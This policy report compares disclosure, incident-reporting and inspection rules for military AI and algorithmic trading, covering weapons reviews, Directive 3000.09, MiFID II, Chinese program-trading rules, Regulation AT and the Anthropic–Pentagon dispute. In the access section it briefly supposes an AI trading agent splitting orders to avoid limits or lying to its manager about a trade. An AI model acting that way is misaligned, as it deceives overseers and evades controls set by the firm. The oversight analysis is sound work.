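The neutral approach fails where the cause matters. A general incident database may list 20 failures at banks as separate software faults, without showing that the same model contributed to 12 of them. A supervisor would need to know this to warn the other banks that use the model. Ordinary reports on outsourcing or weapons safety also have no place to record a model's ability to do AI research.

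Financial supervisors could get much of the benefit of both by adding a few fields to forms that firms already fill in: the model and version, its supplier, what it could do without approval, and whether a person stopped it. The board suggests adding AI questions to existing reporting. Classified frontier development and large training runs at trading firms need separate monitoring, because they can become dangerous before they cause an incident that an ordinary form would record. If a bank did not know which model its software supplier used, it could not complete the new fields, so the supervisor would also need the information from suppliers, many of which are outside its authority.

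## Disclosure: what defence ministries and financial firms must report

Operators hold most of the data that a monitor needs, so what the monitor learns depends on what the law requires them to report, who receives the reports, and what happens if they don't report. Trading firms answer to supervisors that can fine them. Defence ministries report mainly to their own senior officials and sometimes to a legislature, whose strongest penalty is to withhold funding.

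| Rule | Who reports | What | To whom | How often | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article 36 weapon review | Nobody; each state reviews its own weapons | Nothing has to leave the state | Nobody | Each new weapon | None |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Armed services and defence agencies | Design, tests and legal review | Senior Pentagon officials | Before development and before fielding | No approval |
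| US defence acts | The Pentagon | Autonomous weapons approved and deployed; waivers of the directive | Defence committees of Congress | Yearly, and after waivers | None fixed; Congress can withhold money |
| EU algorithmic trading rules | Investment firms | That they trade by algorithm; strategies, limits and tests on request | National supervisors | Once, then on request | Fines of up to 10% of yearly turnover |
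| US order records | Brokers and exchanges | Every order in shares and options | A database open to regulators | By the next trading morning | Fines |
| Chinese program-trading rules | Investors who trade by program | Funds, strategy, order speed and software | Exchanges, usually through a broker | Before trading, and after major changes | Loss of the right to trade by program |

### Legal review of new weapons

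Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires member states to review any new weapon, means or method of warfare that they study, develop, acquire or adopt. They must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. For example, a state's lawyers ask whether soldiers can aim the weapon at military targets alone. The treaty does not require the state to publish the result or disclose that a review took place. Relatively few states are known to have a standing review procedure. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

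The Article 36 duty to review new weapons suits those that stay the same afterwards, such as artillery shells. A drone may receive new recognition software every month, and lawyers must decide which updates make it a new weapon. States also disagree about whether software that only recommends targets is a "means of warfare", so a state could buy a system like Maven without a review.

Reviewers may also have little time. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that in September 2026 the US defence secretary told lawyers to finish reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information. The memo requires a signed explanation for every rejected request. If approvals need no similar explanation, an auditor would later learn more from the files about why requests were rejected than about whether any were approved too quickly.

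### The American directive on autonomous weapons

The United States has one of the most detailed public policies on autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) replaced a 2012 version. The current directive requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This wording does not require a person to approve each attack.

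Senior officials must review autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, in addition to the usual weapons tests and reviews, according to DoD ManTech, a Pentagon manufacturing programme. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon works in realistic conditions and stays within the time and area its commander has set.

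Several kinds of weapon need no senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons (which attack only targets an operator has selected) and supervised systems that defend a base or ship against sudden attack. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review, but not the legal review, when there is an urgent military need.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons is probably the largest gap. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* notes that some weapons can already operate fully autonomously, and that only military doctrine and policy restrict them to semi-autonomous use. A commander could therefore let such a weapon act alone by changing an instruction.

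In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. A week later Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the secretary about the risks of a rapid revision, asking what would protect troops and allies if the new version sped up fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement. The deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 text still seems to be the latest the Pentagon has published.

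### Inventories and national security systems

The simplest form of disclosure is an inventory, which tells a monitor which systems exist. US civilian agencies publish a yearly list of their AI uses under guidance from the White House budget office, most recently memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025. The guidance does not cover AI in national security systems, and the Pentagon does not have to list its other uses individually.

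The definition of a national security system covers any system that handles classified information or involves intelligence, the command of military forces or equipment integral to a weapon. It leaves out routine administration such as payroll and logistics, so a chatbot that answers questions about pensions could qualify for a public list. Because the rule exempts national security systems, it excludes all six of the military uses that most warrant oversight.

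A separate framework, issued with President Biden's National Security Memorandum 25, partly filled this gap. It required defence and intelligence agencies to inventory their high-impact AI uses every year, though not to publish the inventory. NSPM-11 later rescinded the memorandum and its associated guidance. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, by the American privacy group EPIC, argues that the new memorandum gives agencies little guidance on how to protect the constitutional rights it mentions.

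NSPM-11 orders a new policy for AI in national security systems, which must include reporting requirements and be consistent with the civilian rules as far as is appropriate. The policy could restore the inventories or replace them with something weaker, depending on what officials write. The memorandum also defines "AI incident response". None of its public provisions uses the term, though a classified annex might.

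When the memorandum strictly requires reporting, the information stays within the executive branch. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, for instance by keeping the ability to switch off a system that troops depend on. An agency head who grants an exception must personally report it in writing to two of the president's assistants within 30 days, but Congress does not receive a copy under this provision.

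### What Congress receives

Congress has therefore written its own reporting requirements into the yearly defence acts. The act for fiscal 2024 requires the Pentagon to notify the defence committees within 30 days of any change to Directive 3000.09. The fiscal 2025 act also requires a yearly report until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

Section 1061 of the fiscal 2026 act requires the Pentagon to tell the committees which weapon received a waiver, why, and for how long, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Lawfare, an American legal publication, says the section also gives Congress a view of the department's legal analysis. Section 6602 requires each intelligence agency to track qualities of its AI including safety and efficacy, which at least creates records that a committee could request.

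These reports leave out semi-autonomous weapons and targeting software, because neither requires a senior review, so there is nothing to waive. The House of Representatives tried to close part of this gap in its bill for fiscal 2027, which passed by 219 votes to 206 in July 2026 and would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning and target selection. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* quotes Bryan Clark, of the Hudson Institute think tank, calling this a "big change".

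The House bill would also set up a programme to report AI incidents and vulnerabilities. MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate* says the programme would identify, track and fix problems from development and testing through to operation. The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft would instead put the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The phrase would be no more precise, but it would be harder to change, because a defence secretary can rewrite a directive alone but not a statute.

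None of this was law by mid-November 2026. The Senate failed to open debate on the act in July, and Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) listed it as something Congress still had to negotiate and pass. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle it together with the defence budget, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

Congress can punish the Pentagon only indirectly for failing to report. *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) found that the Senate's version of the bill contained many reporting requirements and restricted officials' travel until they met set objectives. Such restrictions inconvenience officials, while a trading firm that ignores its supervisor can lose a tenth of its turnover.

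### Britain

Britain has ratified the first Additional Protocol, and its military lawyers review new weapons under Article 36. The Ministry of Defence does not normally publish the results. In November 2024 it published JSP 936, an internal rulebook for AI, which requires senior officers across the ministry to take responsibility for the ethical use of AI. The rulebook sets out how the ministry intends to govern AI, but not which systems it has or how they perform.

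A separate standard requires central government departments to publish records of algorithmic tools that affect the public. It exempts national security, but it was designed for tools such as benefit checks and would not reveal targeting software even without that exemption. British ministers answer to Parliament, but no law requires them to report each autonomous weapon or waiver, so Britain has weaker formal disclosure than the United States.

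### Military exemptions in AI law

General AI laws do not fill these gaps. Article 2(3) of the EU's AI Act excludes AI systems sold, supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether the operator is an army or a private contractor. The Act does cover products sold for both civilian and military purposes, and it applies when a ministry lends its surveillance software to the police to investigate ordinary crimes.

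The exclusion refers to AI systems, not general-purpose models. A company that sells the same model to the public and to an army therefore keeps its duties as the model's provider, such as documenting the model and, if the model is powerful enough, reporting serious incidents. The European Commission could learn from this information how capable the model is, but not how the army uses it.

Article 3(4) of the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in September 2024, excludes matters of national defence. Under Article 3(2), states need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, but those activities must still comply with international law and respect democratic institutions. California's frontier-model law also excludes lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk.

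These exclusions have a legal basis. The EU's treaties leave national security to member states, and California cannot regulate the US armed forces. But each legislature has left military AI to others, and in most countries no other body has written equivalent rules.

### Trading rules in Europe, America and China

Financial rules are far more specific. Under Article 17 of MiFID II, the EU's main directive on financial markets, an investment firm that trades by algorithm must tell its national supervisor and the supervisor of each exchange or other venue it uses that it does so. Either supervisor may then ask for the firm's strategies, trading limits, risk controls and test results.

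A detailed regulation from 2017 sets out what the firm must do:

- test each algorithm before using it or substantially updating it, in an environment separate from the live market;
- start with cautious limits on the number and value of orders;
- monitor trading in real time, with alerts within five seconds of a problem;
- keep a kill function that can immediately cancel all its unexecuted orders at every venue;
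- assess its systems every year, including a stress test with twice the highest message traffic of the past six months.

The firm's risk staff write the yearly assessment, its auditors check it and its senior managers approve it. The supervisor sees it only on request. Firms must also report their completed trades by the next working day, and each report includes a code for the person or algorithm that made the investment decision. A supervisor can therefore link a series of unusual trades to one algorithm at one firm.

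The main American rule, the SEC's market-access rule, applies to brokers. Adopted a few months after the crash of May 2010, it requires them to check every order before it reaches an exchange and to block those that are plainly wrong or exceed preset limits. The broker's chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply, but the certificate stays in the broker's files. In 2013 Knight Capital became the first firm the SEC punished under this rule, with a $12 million penalty that was less than 3% of what the fault had cost.

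The SEC also ordered exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that tracks each order from when a broker receives it until it is executed or cancelled. It would have made the 2010 crash easier to reconstruct, but it covers only shares and options, and the crash began in futures.

China requires the most detail in advance. Since October 2024, national rules have required anyone who trades shares by computer program to report before trading. The investor must state the size and source of the funds, any borrowing, the type and main content of the strategy, the highest rate of orders, and the name, version and developer of the software. Accounts that place or cancel at least 300 orders in a second, or 20,000 in a day, count as high-frequency. Their holders must also submit the location of their servers, test reports and a plan for breakdowns.

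The software fields are valuable because they could show that many investors depend on the same developer. American order records do not name the software behind an order, and a European algorithm code identifies an algorithm only within one firm. But a Chinese fund that wrote its own program around a rented language model might truthfully name itself as the developer, so the model's supplier would not appear.

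### Which duties would catch a general-purpose agent

Authorities wrote most of these rules for programs that do one job in a way their owners can describe. In a single day, a general-purpose agent might research a company, write a new trading program and negotiate with a broker by email.

| Duty | Would it cover such an agent? | Where it assumes a fixed system |
|---|---|---|
| US senior review of weapons | Only if the agent selects and attacks targets itself | Reviewers approve one design for a set purpose |
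| EU notice of algorithmic trading | Yes, if the agent decides the price, timing or size of orders | One notice covers any number of later changes |
| EU testing | Yes, on the same condition | Behaviour should stay as tested until the next update |
| EU kill function | Partly | It cancels orders, but not payments or private deals |
| US order checks and records | Yes, for shares and options | They make no assumption, but do not name the model |
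| Chinese software report | Yes | The investor must describe the strategy in advance |

Rules about orders remain the most effective as AI becomes more capable, because an order looks the same whatever produced it. Rules about algorithms are weaker, such as the requirement that European firms ensure a trading system "does not behave in an unintended manner". A tester can check this for a program with a few hundred possible responses, but not for an agent that can write any text and run any code.

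Model updates can also make test results out of date. Suppose a bank tests an agent in March, and the company that supplies its language model changes the model in April. The March results no longer describe the system in use, even though the bank has altered nothing and may not know about the change. The bank could reduce this risk if the supplier agreed by contract to keep one version running and to give notice before replacing it.

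The largest gap in trading rules is that they don't cover agents that only advise. If a language model recommends a trade and a person enters the order by hand, European law does not count this as algorithmic trading. Directive 3000.09 likewise does not cover systems that only advise on using weapons. Since most ministries and banks so far use general-purpose AI as an adviser, much of what a monitor would want to know falls outside both sets of rules. The House's plan to extend the directive to target selection is the most direct attempt to change this.

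### The Financial Stability Board's twelve practices

The newest international text on financial AI deals with agents directly but is not binding. In June 2026 the FSB (2026) consulted on practices for all types of financial institution, and it published the final version on 15 October. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026), the final report has 12 practices in two groups, one on governance across the organisation and the other on managing risk from an AI system's development to its deployment. The FSB calls them a toolkit that firms can adapt, and it intends to update them. The draft also had 12 practices, but in three groups, according to A&O Shearman's *FSB consults on sound practices for responsible adoption of AI* (2026).

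Under the draft, firms should limit what agents may do and require human approval for high-risk actions, such as payments above a certain size. A firm would have to add up the payments of all agents acting on the same instruction, so that they couldn't avoid approval by splitting a payment. According to Reuters (2026), the draft also suggested that firms could treat agents as "synthetic employees" and adapt their personnel controls to them. This might mean giving each agent a defined job, a named manager and access to only the accounts it needs. The comparison is imperfect because a bank can't deter an agent by threatening to dismiss it.

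The FSB's draft practices were not written for the risks of frontier models, as the law firm Orrick (2026) notes, although some of the practices would help with them. They don't require firms to tell a supervisor anything, but they may lead to disclosure indirectly, because a supervisor can ask to see a bank's AI inventory once the bank has one. In *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026), Skadden advises firms to keep a central inventory of their AI, and expects the practices to influence supervisors in several countries.

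GFMA (2026), a trade association for large financial firms, broadly agreed with the draft's account of benefits and risks, but argued that authorities should not turn its practices and case studies into prescriptive rules. This argument has some merit, since a rule that suits a global bank may be absurd for a small insurer. But the firms that most need a voluntary practice are the least likely to adopt it. Requiring an inventory while leaving controls voluntary would be a reasonable compromise, because supervisors could then see which firms had set no limits on their agents.

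### Near misses

Incident rules usually apply after a service has failed. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a financial firm must report a computer incident within 4 hours of classifying it as major and within 24 hours of becoming aware of it. The firm must then file a fuller report within 72 hours of the first, and a final one about a month later. The law defines an incident as an event that compromises the security of computer systems and harms data or services. This definition might not cover terrible investments made by an AI agent while every computer works normally.

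Britain's FCA plans to go further by extending its existing rules on major incidents to significant AI failures and near misses, a plan it confirmed in October 2026, according to Legal 500. Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data officer, called near-miss reporting for agents a regulatory priority. The FCA says it does not need new powers over AI for now. The British survey of October 2026 found that firms more often control data risks before deployment than monitor a system afterwards, a weakness the plan would help with.

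Much will depend on how the FCA defines a near miss. If every blocked payment counted, a large bank might send thousands of reports a day, and nobody would read them. It may be better to count only cases in which every safeguard but the last failed to stop an event that the firm would have had to report.

Suppose a firm's agents make 1,000 serious errors a year, and two independent safeguards each stop 90% of the errors that reach them. The first stops 900 errors, the second stops 90, and 10 cause harm. Under such a rule, the supervisor would receive 90 near-miss reports, nine times the number of harmful errors, without having to read about the 900 errors the first safeguard stopped.

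The number of near misses alone can mislead. If the second safeguard weakened and stopped only 80% of the errors that reached it, near misses would fall from 90 to 80 while harmful errors doubled from 10 to 20. A supervisor who looked only at near misses would think the firm had improved. The share of errors that the last safeguard stops is the better warning, because it would fall from 90% to 80%.

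Firms also need a reason to report their own mistakes. American aviation has had a working model since 1976. Pilots send reports of near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing the lessons. If a pilot reports an unintentional violation within ten days, the aviation regulator normally imposes no penalty. A similar system for finance could protect a bank that reported promptly while still punishing one that hid the same event.

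Armed forces could use a similar system. The closest proposal is the House's incident programme, which would cover testing as well as operations. Including testing matters because most near misses with a new weapon should occur before anyone uses it in war. The Pentagon would run the programme, so outsiders would benefit only if its findings reached Congress or the public.

### Models that a trading firm trains for itself

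A fund that trained a powerful model and kept it for its own use could escape all the trading rules until the model placed an order. Frontier-model laws might still apply to the fund, depending on what the model can do and where the fund is located.

The EU's AI Act applies to general-purpose models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks. A model that only predicts prices is not general-purpose, however much compute a fund used to train it. The indicative criterion in the European Commission's guidelines is more than 10²³ FLOP of training compute and the ability to generate language, images or video.

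If the fund's model is general, the next issue is whether the fund has placed it on the market. According to the Act's recitals, which explain how to read it, a developer does this when it builds its own model into a product or service. There is an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A firm that trades only its own money could probably use this exception. A hedge fund that used the model to manage clients' money would find it harder, because trading is the service those clients pay for. No court seems to have ruled on either case.

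California's law, in force since January 2026, depends less on whether a model is released. It covers anyone who trains a general model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its stricter duties apply if the developer and its affiliates earn more than $500 million a year. Such a developer must regularly send the state a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of the model. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days and can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

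A large trading firm could therefore have to report to California about a general model it never released, if the firm had enough connection to the state. But the law counts an event as catastrophic only if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, and only if it is of a certain kind, such as an AI helping with a biological weapon, or carrying out a cyberattack or theft without meaningful human oversight. A market crash that resulted from legal but foolish trades would not count.

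Neither law would have exposed High-Flyer's cluster before it trained anything. To do that, a financial supervisor would have to ask firms directly about their chips and training runs. Two or three questions a year, sent only to firms with more than a few thousand advanced chips, would probably be enough to find the next such firm, if it answered honestly.

### Whether secrecy rules out disclosure

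Militaries have good reason to keep secrets. If an enemy learned that a drone misidentifies vehicles in snow, it would move its vehicles in snow. Trading firms do too, since a rival that knew a fund's strategy could copy it or trade against it.

Legislatures and supervisors already have ways to handle sensitive information. The US defence committees receive classified reports, and financial supervisors can require firms to disclose secrets, which the supervisors must by law protect. In *Proceed with Caution* (2023), a report on AI in weapons, a committee of Britain's House of Lords accepted that some information was highly sensitive but said ministers should not use secrecy to avoid accountability.

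Members of a closed committee may lack the staff to understand a technical report, and they cannot ask outside experts about it or tell voters what they have found. They may also come to share the outlook of the department they oversee. Military disclosure still requires a closed committee, but these weaknesses make it a poor substitute for other forms of disclosure.

Different readers can receive different levels of detail. For a targeting system, the public might learn that it exists and whether a person approves each target. A committee could receive approval times, refusal rates and known errors, while only cleared specialists would learn the exact conditions in which the system fails. An enemy would learn little from the public information, since Palantir already advertises what Maven does.

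Totals can also reveal a trend without exposing any one operator. Large American hedge fund advisers file a confidential form about their investments and borrowing, and the SEC publishes combined figures. After a six-month delay, a ministry could publish the total number of AI-recommended targets that its officers approved and refused across all theatres. This works badly where there are few operators, because if a country has only one drone unit, the total would reveal that unit's figures.

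American experience suggests that a government can publish such figures, but that a later one can easily stop. In 2016 President Obama ordered a yearly public summary of strikes outside active war zones and the deaths they caused. President Trump revoked that requirement in 2019. A separate report on civilian casualties survived because Congress had required it by law. Reporting requirements for military AI should therefore be set by statute rather than executive order if they are meant to outlast one government.

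### Cost and unclear definitions

A large bank may have thousands of models, and a full report on each would be expensive and mostly useless. Reporting would cost much less if the bank covered only systems with significant authority and took the data from logs it already keeps. Some of this work is under way in defence. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that, since September 2026, Pentagon software teams that use AI have had to record the models, versions and significant datasets involved. The rule covers AI that helps to write or test software, not every weapon that contains AI, but it weakens any claim that such records are impractical.

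The supervisor's workload also matters. A supervisor who receives too many reports could overlook an urgent one, as Knight's staff did, so a short report that an expert reads is more useful than a long one that goes unread.

The objection about definitions is stronger. In *Benchmark I*, Afina and Mannsperger describe the Goalkeeper, a gun on Dutch warships that can target incoming missiles largely on its own. The Dutch do not class its optimisation algorithm as AI, so the gun would appear in an inventory of autonomous weapons but not in one of AI. A financial firm could similarly avoid an AI rule by describing its model as statistical.

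Definitions based on function avoid much of this trouble. Directive 3000.09 classifies a weapon by whether it selects and attacks targets without further action by its operator, and European trading law classifies trading by whether a computer decides the details of an order. Neither definition mentions AI. Borderline cases remain, as the semi-autonomous weapons show, but a regulator can reduce them by asking what a system can do as well as what its current instructions permit.

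### Reports that flatter the reporter

Closed committees, tiered detail and published totals change who reads a report, but the operator still writes it, and its formal statements can provide little assurance. The SEC found that Knight's chief executive stated in a 2012 certificate that the firm had processes for complying with the market-access rule, but did not certify that its controls actually complied, a difference that a hurried reader could miss.

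Penalties for false statements help because they make lying riskier for a firm's managers than admitting a fault. In Britain, individual senior managers can be held responsible for their firm's AI systems. Penalties do less to prevent false reports by people who are too optimistic. A manager who believes the controls work will sign the form, and a commander who has never measured how carefully his officers check targets may honestly report that they check them all.

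Financial supervisors can check some of what firms report against order records such as the Consolidated Audit Trail, but defence committees rarely have a similar record to check a ministry's reports against. The AI company that supplies a ministry's model might hold usage logs, but on a classified network the ministry may control those too.

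## Access: who may examine the systems

How much an outsider can learn about a system depends on what the operator lets them examine. The table lists five levels of access, starting with the least intrusive.

| Level | What it can reveal about a targeting tool | What it can reveal about a trading agent |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and interviews | The rules for approving targets, and whether officers know them | The agent's limits, and who may raise them |
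| Queries to the running system | How it ranks invented targets, such as an ambulance parked near a tank | Whether it trades on an inside tip, or splits an order to avoid a limit |
| Logs | How long each approval took, and how often officers refused | Each order, the data that preceded it, and any human override |
| Code and weights | Hidden rules, and abilities that ordinary use does not bring out | The same, and possibly signs of deception in the model's internal activity |
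| Permanent presence on site | Whether officers skip checks when they are busy | Whether managers loosen the limits after a profitable month |

Documents and interviews reveal only what the staff know. Nobody at Knight Capital could have told an interviewer that one server lacked the new code, because nobody had noticed.

Inspectors can uncover unexpected behaviour by querying a system, but they can easily miss rare errors. If a targeting tool mistakes a hospital for a barracks once in every 10,000 images, an inspector who tries 1,000 images has less than a 10% chance of seeing the mistake. Logs record what happened in real use, but they don't show what an officer was looking at when he pressed "approve" or what the system would do in a future war.

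An inspector can read ordinary code to find out exactly when a program will act, but a model's weights, the numbers set in training, contain no such readable rules. With access to the weights, the inspector can still watch the model's internal activity and train it further to bring out hidden abilities. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper et al., 2024) argues that testers who can only query a model will miss faults that this deeper access would expose.

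Deeper access to a model does not replace access to records of its use. An inspector with the weights of a targeting model but no logs might understand the model very well without knowing how the army used it.

### Regulation AT

American regulators and trading firms spent almost five years arguing over access to trading code. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates American futures markets, proposed Regulation Automated Trading (Regulation AT) in December 2015. It would have required firms that traded by algorithm to install risk controls and file yearly reports, and some to register for the first time.

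They would also have had to keep a "source code repository" that recorded who changed the code, when and why. The CFTC's ordinary record-keeping rule would have covered this repository, so its staff could have inspected the code without a subpoena, a formal legal demand that the recipient can contest.

CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016) summarises the comments that followed. The advocacy group Better Markets called the code provision the most important in the proposal, arguing that investigators could not reconstruct a manipulative algorithm from market data alone. Many trading firms and their associations objected that code was valuable property that hackers might steal from a government server. Some thought inspection without a subpoena would violate the Constitution. FIA (2016), the futures industry's association, reported that members of both parties questioned the plan at a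 House of Representatives hearing in July 2016.

The dispute was partly a misunderstanding. The CFTC said it had never meant to collect every firm's code, only to require firms to keep it and produce it when necessary.

Other critics said code alone would not explain much. At a public meeting in June 2016, KCG Holdings, the company formed when Knight Capital merged with a rival, said it would start investigating a strange trade with the log files and might later bring in a developer to explain the code. The trading firm Optiver said logs could help show whether a person, market data, a changed setting or the code itself had triggered an order.

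The CFTC accepted much of this. In November 2016 it voted 2 to 1 to approve a revised proposal, according to WatersTechnology's *CFTC Pushes Forward with Reg AT, Source Code Provision as Giancarlo Dissents*. Firms would have to keep their code, records of changes and logs for five years. Staff could see them only through a subpoena or a new procedure called a "special call", and the commissioners would have to approve either one. The CFTC said staff might read the code at the firm's offices or on computers with no network connection. A minimum trading volume would limit most duties to about 120 firms, down from the CFTC's first estimate of 420.

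J. Christopher Giancarlo cast the dissenting vote. In *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2016), he pointed out that the CFTC could already subpoena code. Both a subpoena and a special call needed a vote of the commissioners, so a special call would be no faster. The difference was that the code's owner could challenge a subpoena's scope, timing and manner, but would have no say over a special call.

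Giancarlo cited recent examples of data theft. Hackers had taken 21.5 million records from the government's personnel office, and a former employee of a banking regulator had copied thousands of files onto two thumb drives that he could not later find. The CFTC explained that it might read code on site or offline, but the rule did not guarantee this. Giancarlo also warned that other regulators, and foreign governments such as China's, would make the same demand of technology companies. Firms that bought their software from suppliers would be liable for producing code that those suppliers had already refused to hand over.

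Giancarlo became chairman in 2017, and the proposal went no further. In June 2020 the CFTC voted 3–2 to withdraw it and ruled out new requirements for firms to hand over code without a subpoena. The statements in the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) show that the commissioners still disagreed. Heath Tarbert, by then the chairman, argued that the proposal would have fixed a 2015 list of risk controls in place while technology changed. Rostin Behnam replied that disruptions had continued, including one in 2019 when message data in a major futures market reportedly grew tenfold. Dan Berkovitz conceded that parts of the plan might have gone too far but saw no reason to discard the rest.

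In December 2020 the CFTC instead adopted three principles by 4 votes to 1 (Sullivan & Cromwell, 2020). The CFTC's *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021) require exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, to apply risk controls to all electronic orders, and to tell the CFTC about significant disruptions. The principles apply to exchanges rather than trading firms and gave the CFTC no new access to code.

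### Lessons for access to model weights

A regulator that demanded model weights would face the same objections, some of them stronger. A thief who copied a frontier model's weights could run the model without the developer's safeguards, so the theft would endanger people other than the owner. Weights are also harder to interpret than code. A bank that rents a language model never holds its weights, which makes the problem of bought software more common than it was in 2016.

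An inspector can avoid most of these difficulties by not copying the model. The developer could keep the weights on its own computers while the inspector chose the tests, observed the model's internal activity and took away only the results. Given what happened with Regulation AT, a regulator would be wise to write these protections into the rule itself. The inspector would still need a way to check that the model being tested is the one in use.

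A duty to preserve models would probably meet less opposition. The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds, opposed the code repository but supported a duty to preserve code and records of changes. Preserving models would also be cheap, since a model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on one ordinary disk. Without a preserved copy, investigators might find after a crash that the supplier had already replaced the model.

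European law goes further than the CFTC tried to. Under the AI Act, the European Commission may evaluate a general-purpose model when the documents it has obtained are insufficient. It can request access to the model, including its source code, through the developer's interface or other technical means, and can fine a company that refuses. This power does not extend to an agent that a bank builds with the model.

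### Supervisors' powers over AI suppliers

Financial supervisors can also gain access to banks' suppliers through contracts. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a contract for a computer service that supports a critical or important function must give the financial firm and its supervisor rights of access, inspection and audit. A small fund may struggle to use these rights against a supplier many times its size.

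European authorities can designate a supplier as critical based on how many important firms depend on it and how easily they could replace it. A lead overseer may then demand documents, question staff and inspect the supplier's premises. Inspections outside the EU need the supplier's consent, which matters because the leading AI developers are American.

A supplier that obstructs the overseer can face daily fines of up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The overseer's recommendations about risk are not binding, but national supervisors can, as a last resort, order banks to stop using the supplier's service.

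The EU's first list, published in November 2025, named 19 companies. It included Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, which all sell access to AI models, but no company that mainly develops them, such as OpenAI or Anthropic.

In Britain, the Treasury decides which suppliers are critical, and the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority oversee the services they sell to financial firms. The regulators can demand information, commission expert reports and ultimately stop a supplier from serving the sector. The rules took effect in January 2025. A year later, the Treasury had not designated any suppliers, and the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged it to designate the AI and cloud providers it considered critical by the end of 2026. The Treasury does not seem to have designated a specialist AI developer since.

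Designating a developer would help, but both systems are mainly about keeping services running. An overseer can clearly ask whether a model would remain available after a fire in a data centre, but may not be able to make the developer test whether the model lies to its manager about a trade. Designation on resilience grounds might therefore reassure banks that a model will stay available without anyone having examined its judgement.

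### Inspectors, auditors and legislators in defence

Defence has no equivalent of a financial supervisor, but some officials can see secret systems. The Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, has a broad right to the department's records and can subpoena documents from contractors. The defence secretary may block an inquiry on national security grounds if it concerns operational plans, intelligence or certain other sensitive matters, but the inspector general must then inform Congress.

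In 2022 the Pentagon inspector general's office evaluated how Project Maven managed its contracts, but it did not test whether Maven identified targets correctly. The office's independence is also less secure than the law suggests. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials.

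The US Government Accountability Office answers to Congress, so the Pentagon cannot dismiss the office's head. Its auditors with security clearances have a legal right to see most Pentagon records, and Britain's National Audit Office has similar rights to Ministry of Defence records. Auditors at both offices work mainly from documents and interviews. They can discover that nobody is monitoring a system, but they would need more engineers and computing equipment to monitor it themselves.

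Members of Congress can receive classified briefings without a security clearance, although their staff need one. A committee can summon officials and demand documents, but it would gain more from a small team of cleared engineers with the right to run the system on test data.

The Pentagon's Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic trials of major weapons and reports on them to Congress. It is probably the natural place to test a targeting tool as officers use it, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff by about half in May 2025.

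Governments have also created institutes to test AI, including Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. These institutes test leading models, often before release, under agreements with the developers. A ministry can learn from the results that a model it plans to buy is good at hacking or easily tricked, but the tests do not normally cover the ministry's own version of the model.

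### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A model's developer knows it better than any inspector and might be well placed to notice misuse. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested how much influence a developer has over a military customer.

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful uses", and Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. When talks failed, Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply chain risk, and he issued the formal determination four days later, on 3 March. The determination relied on two laws that allow the Pentagon to keep a supplier's products out of its contractors' work.

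Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts, with opposite results. On 27 August Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, struck down the designation based on a law about the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a military system. She found no meaningful threat to national security and called the designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The Pentagon could still stop buying Claude (the newsletter Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*).

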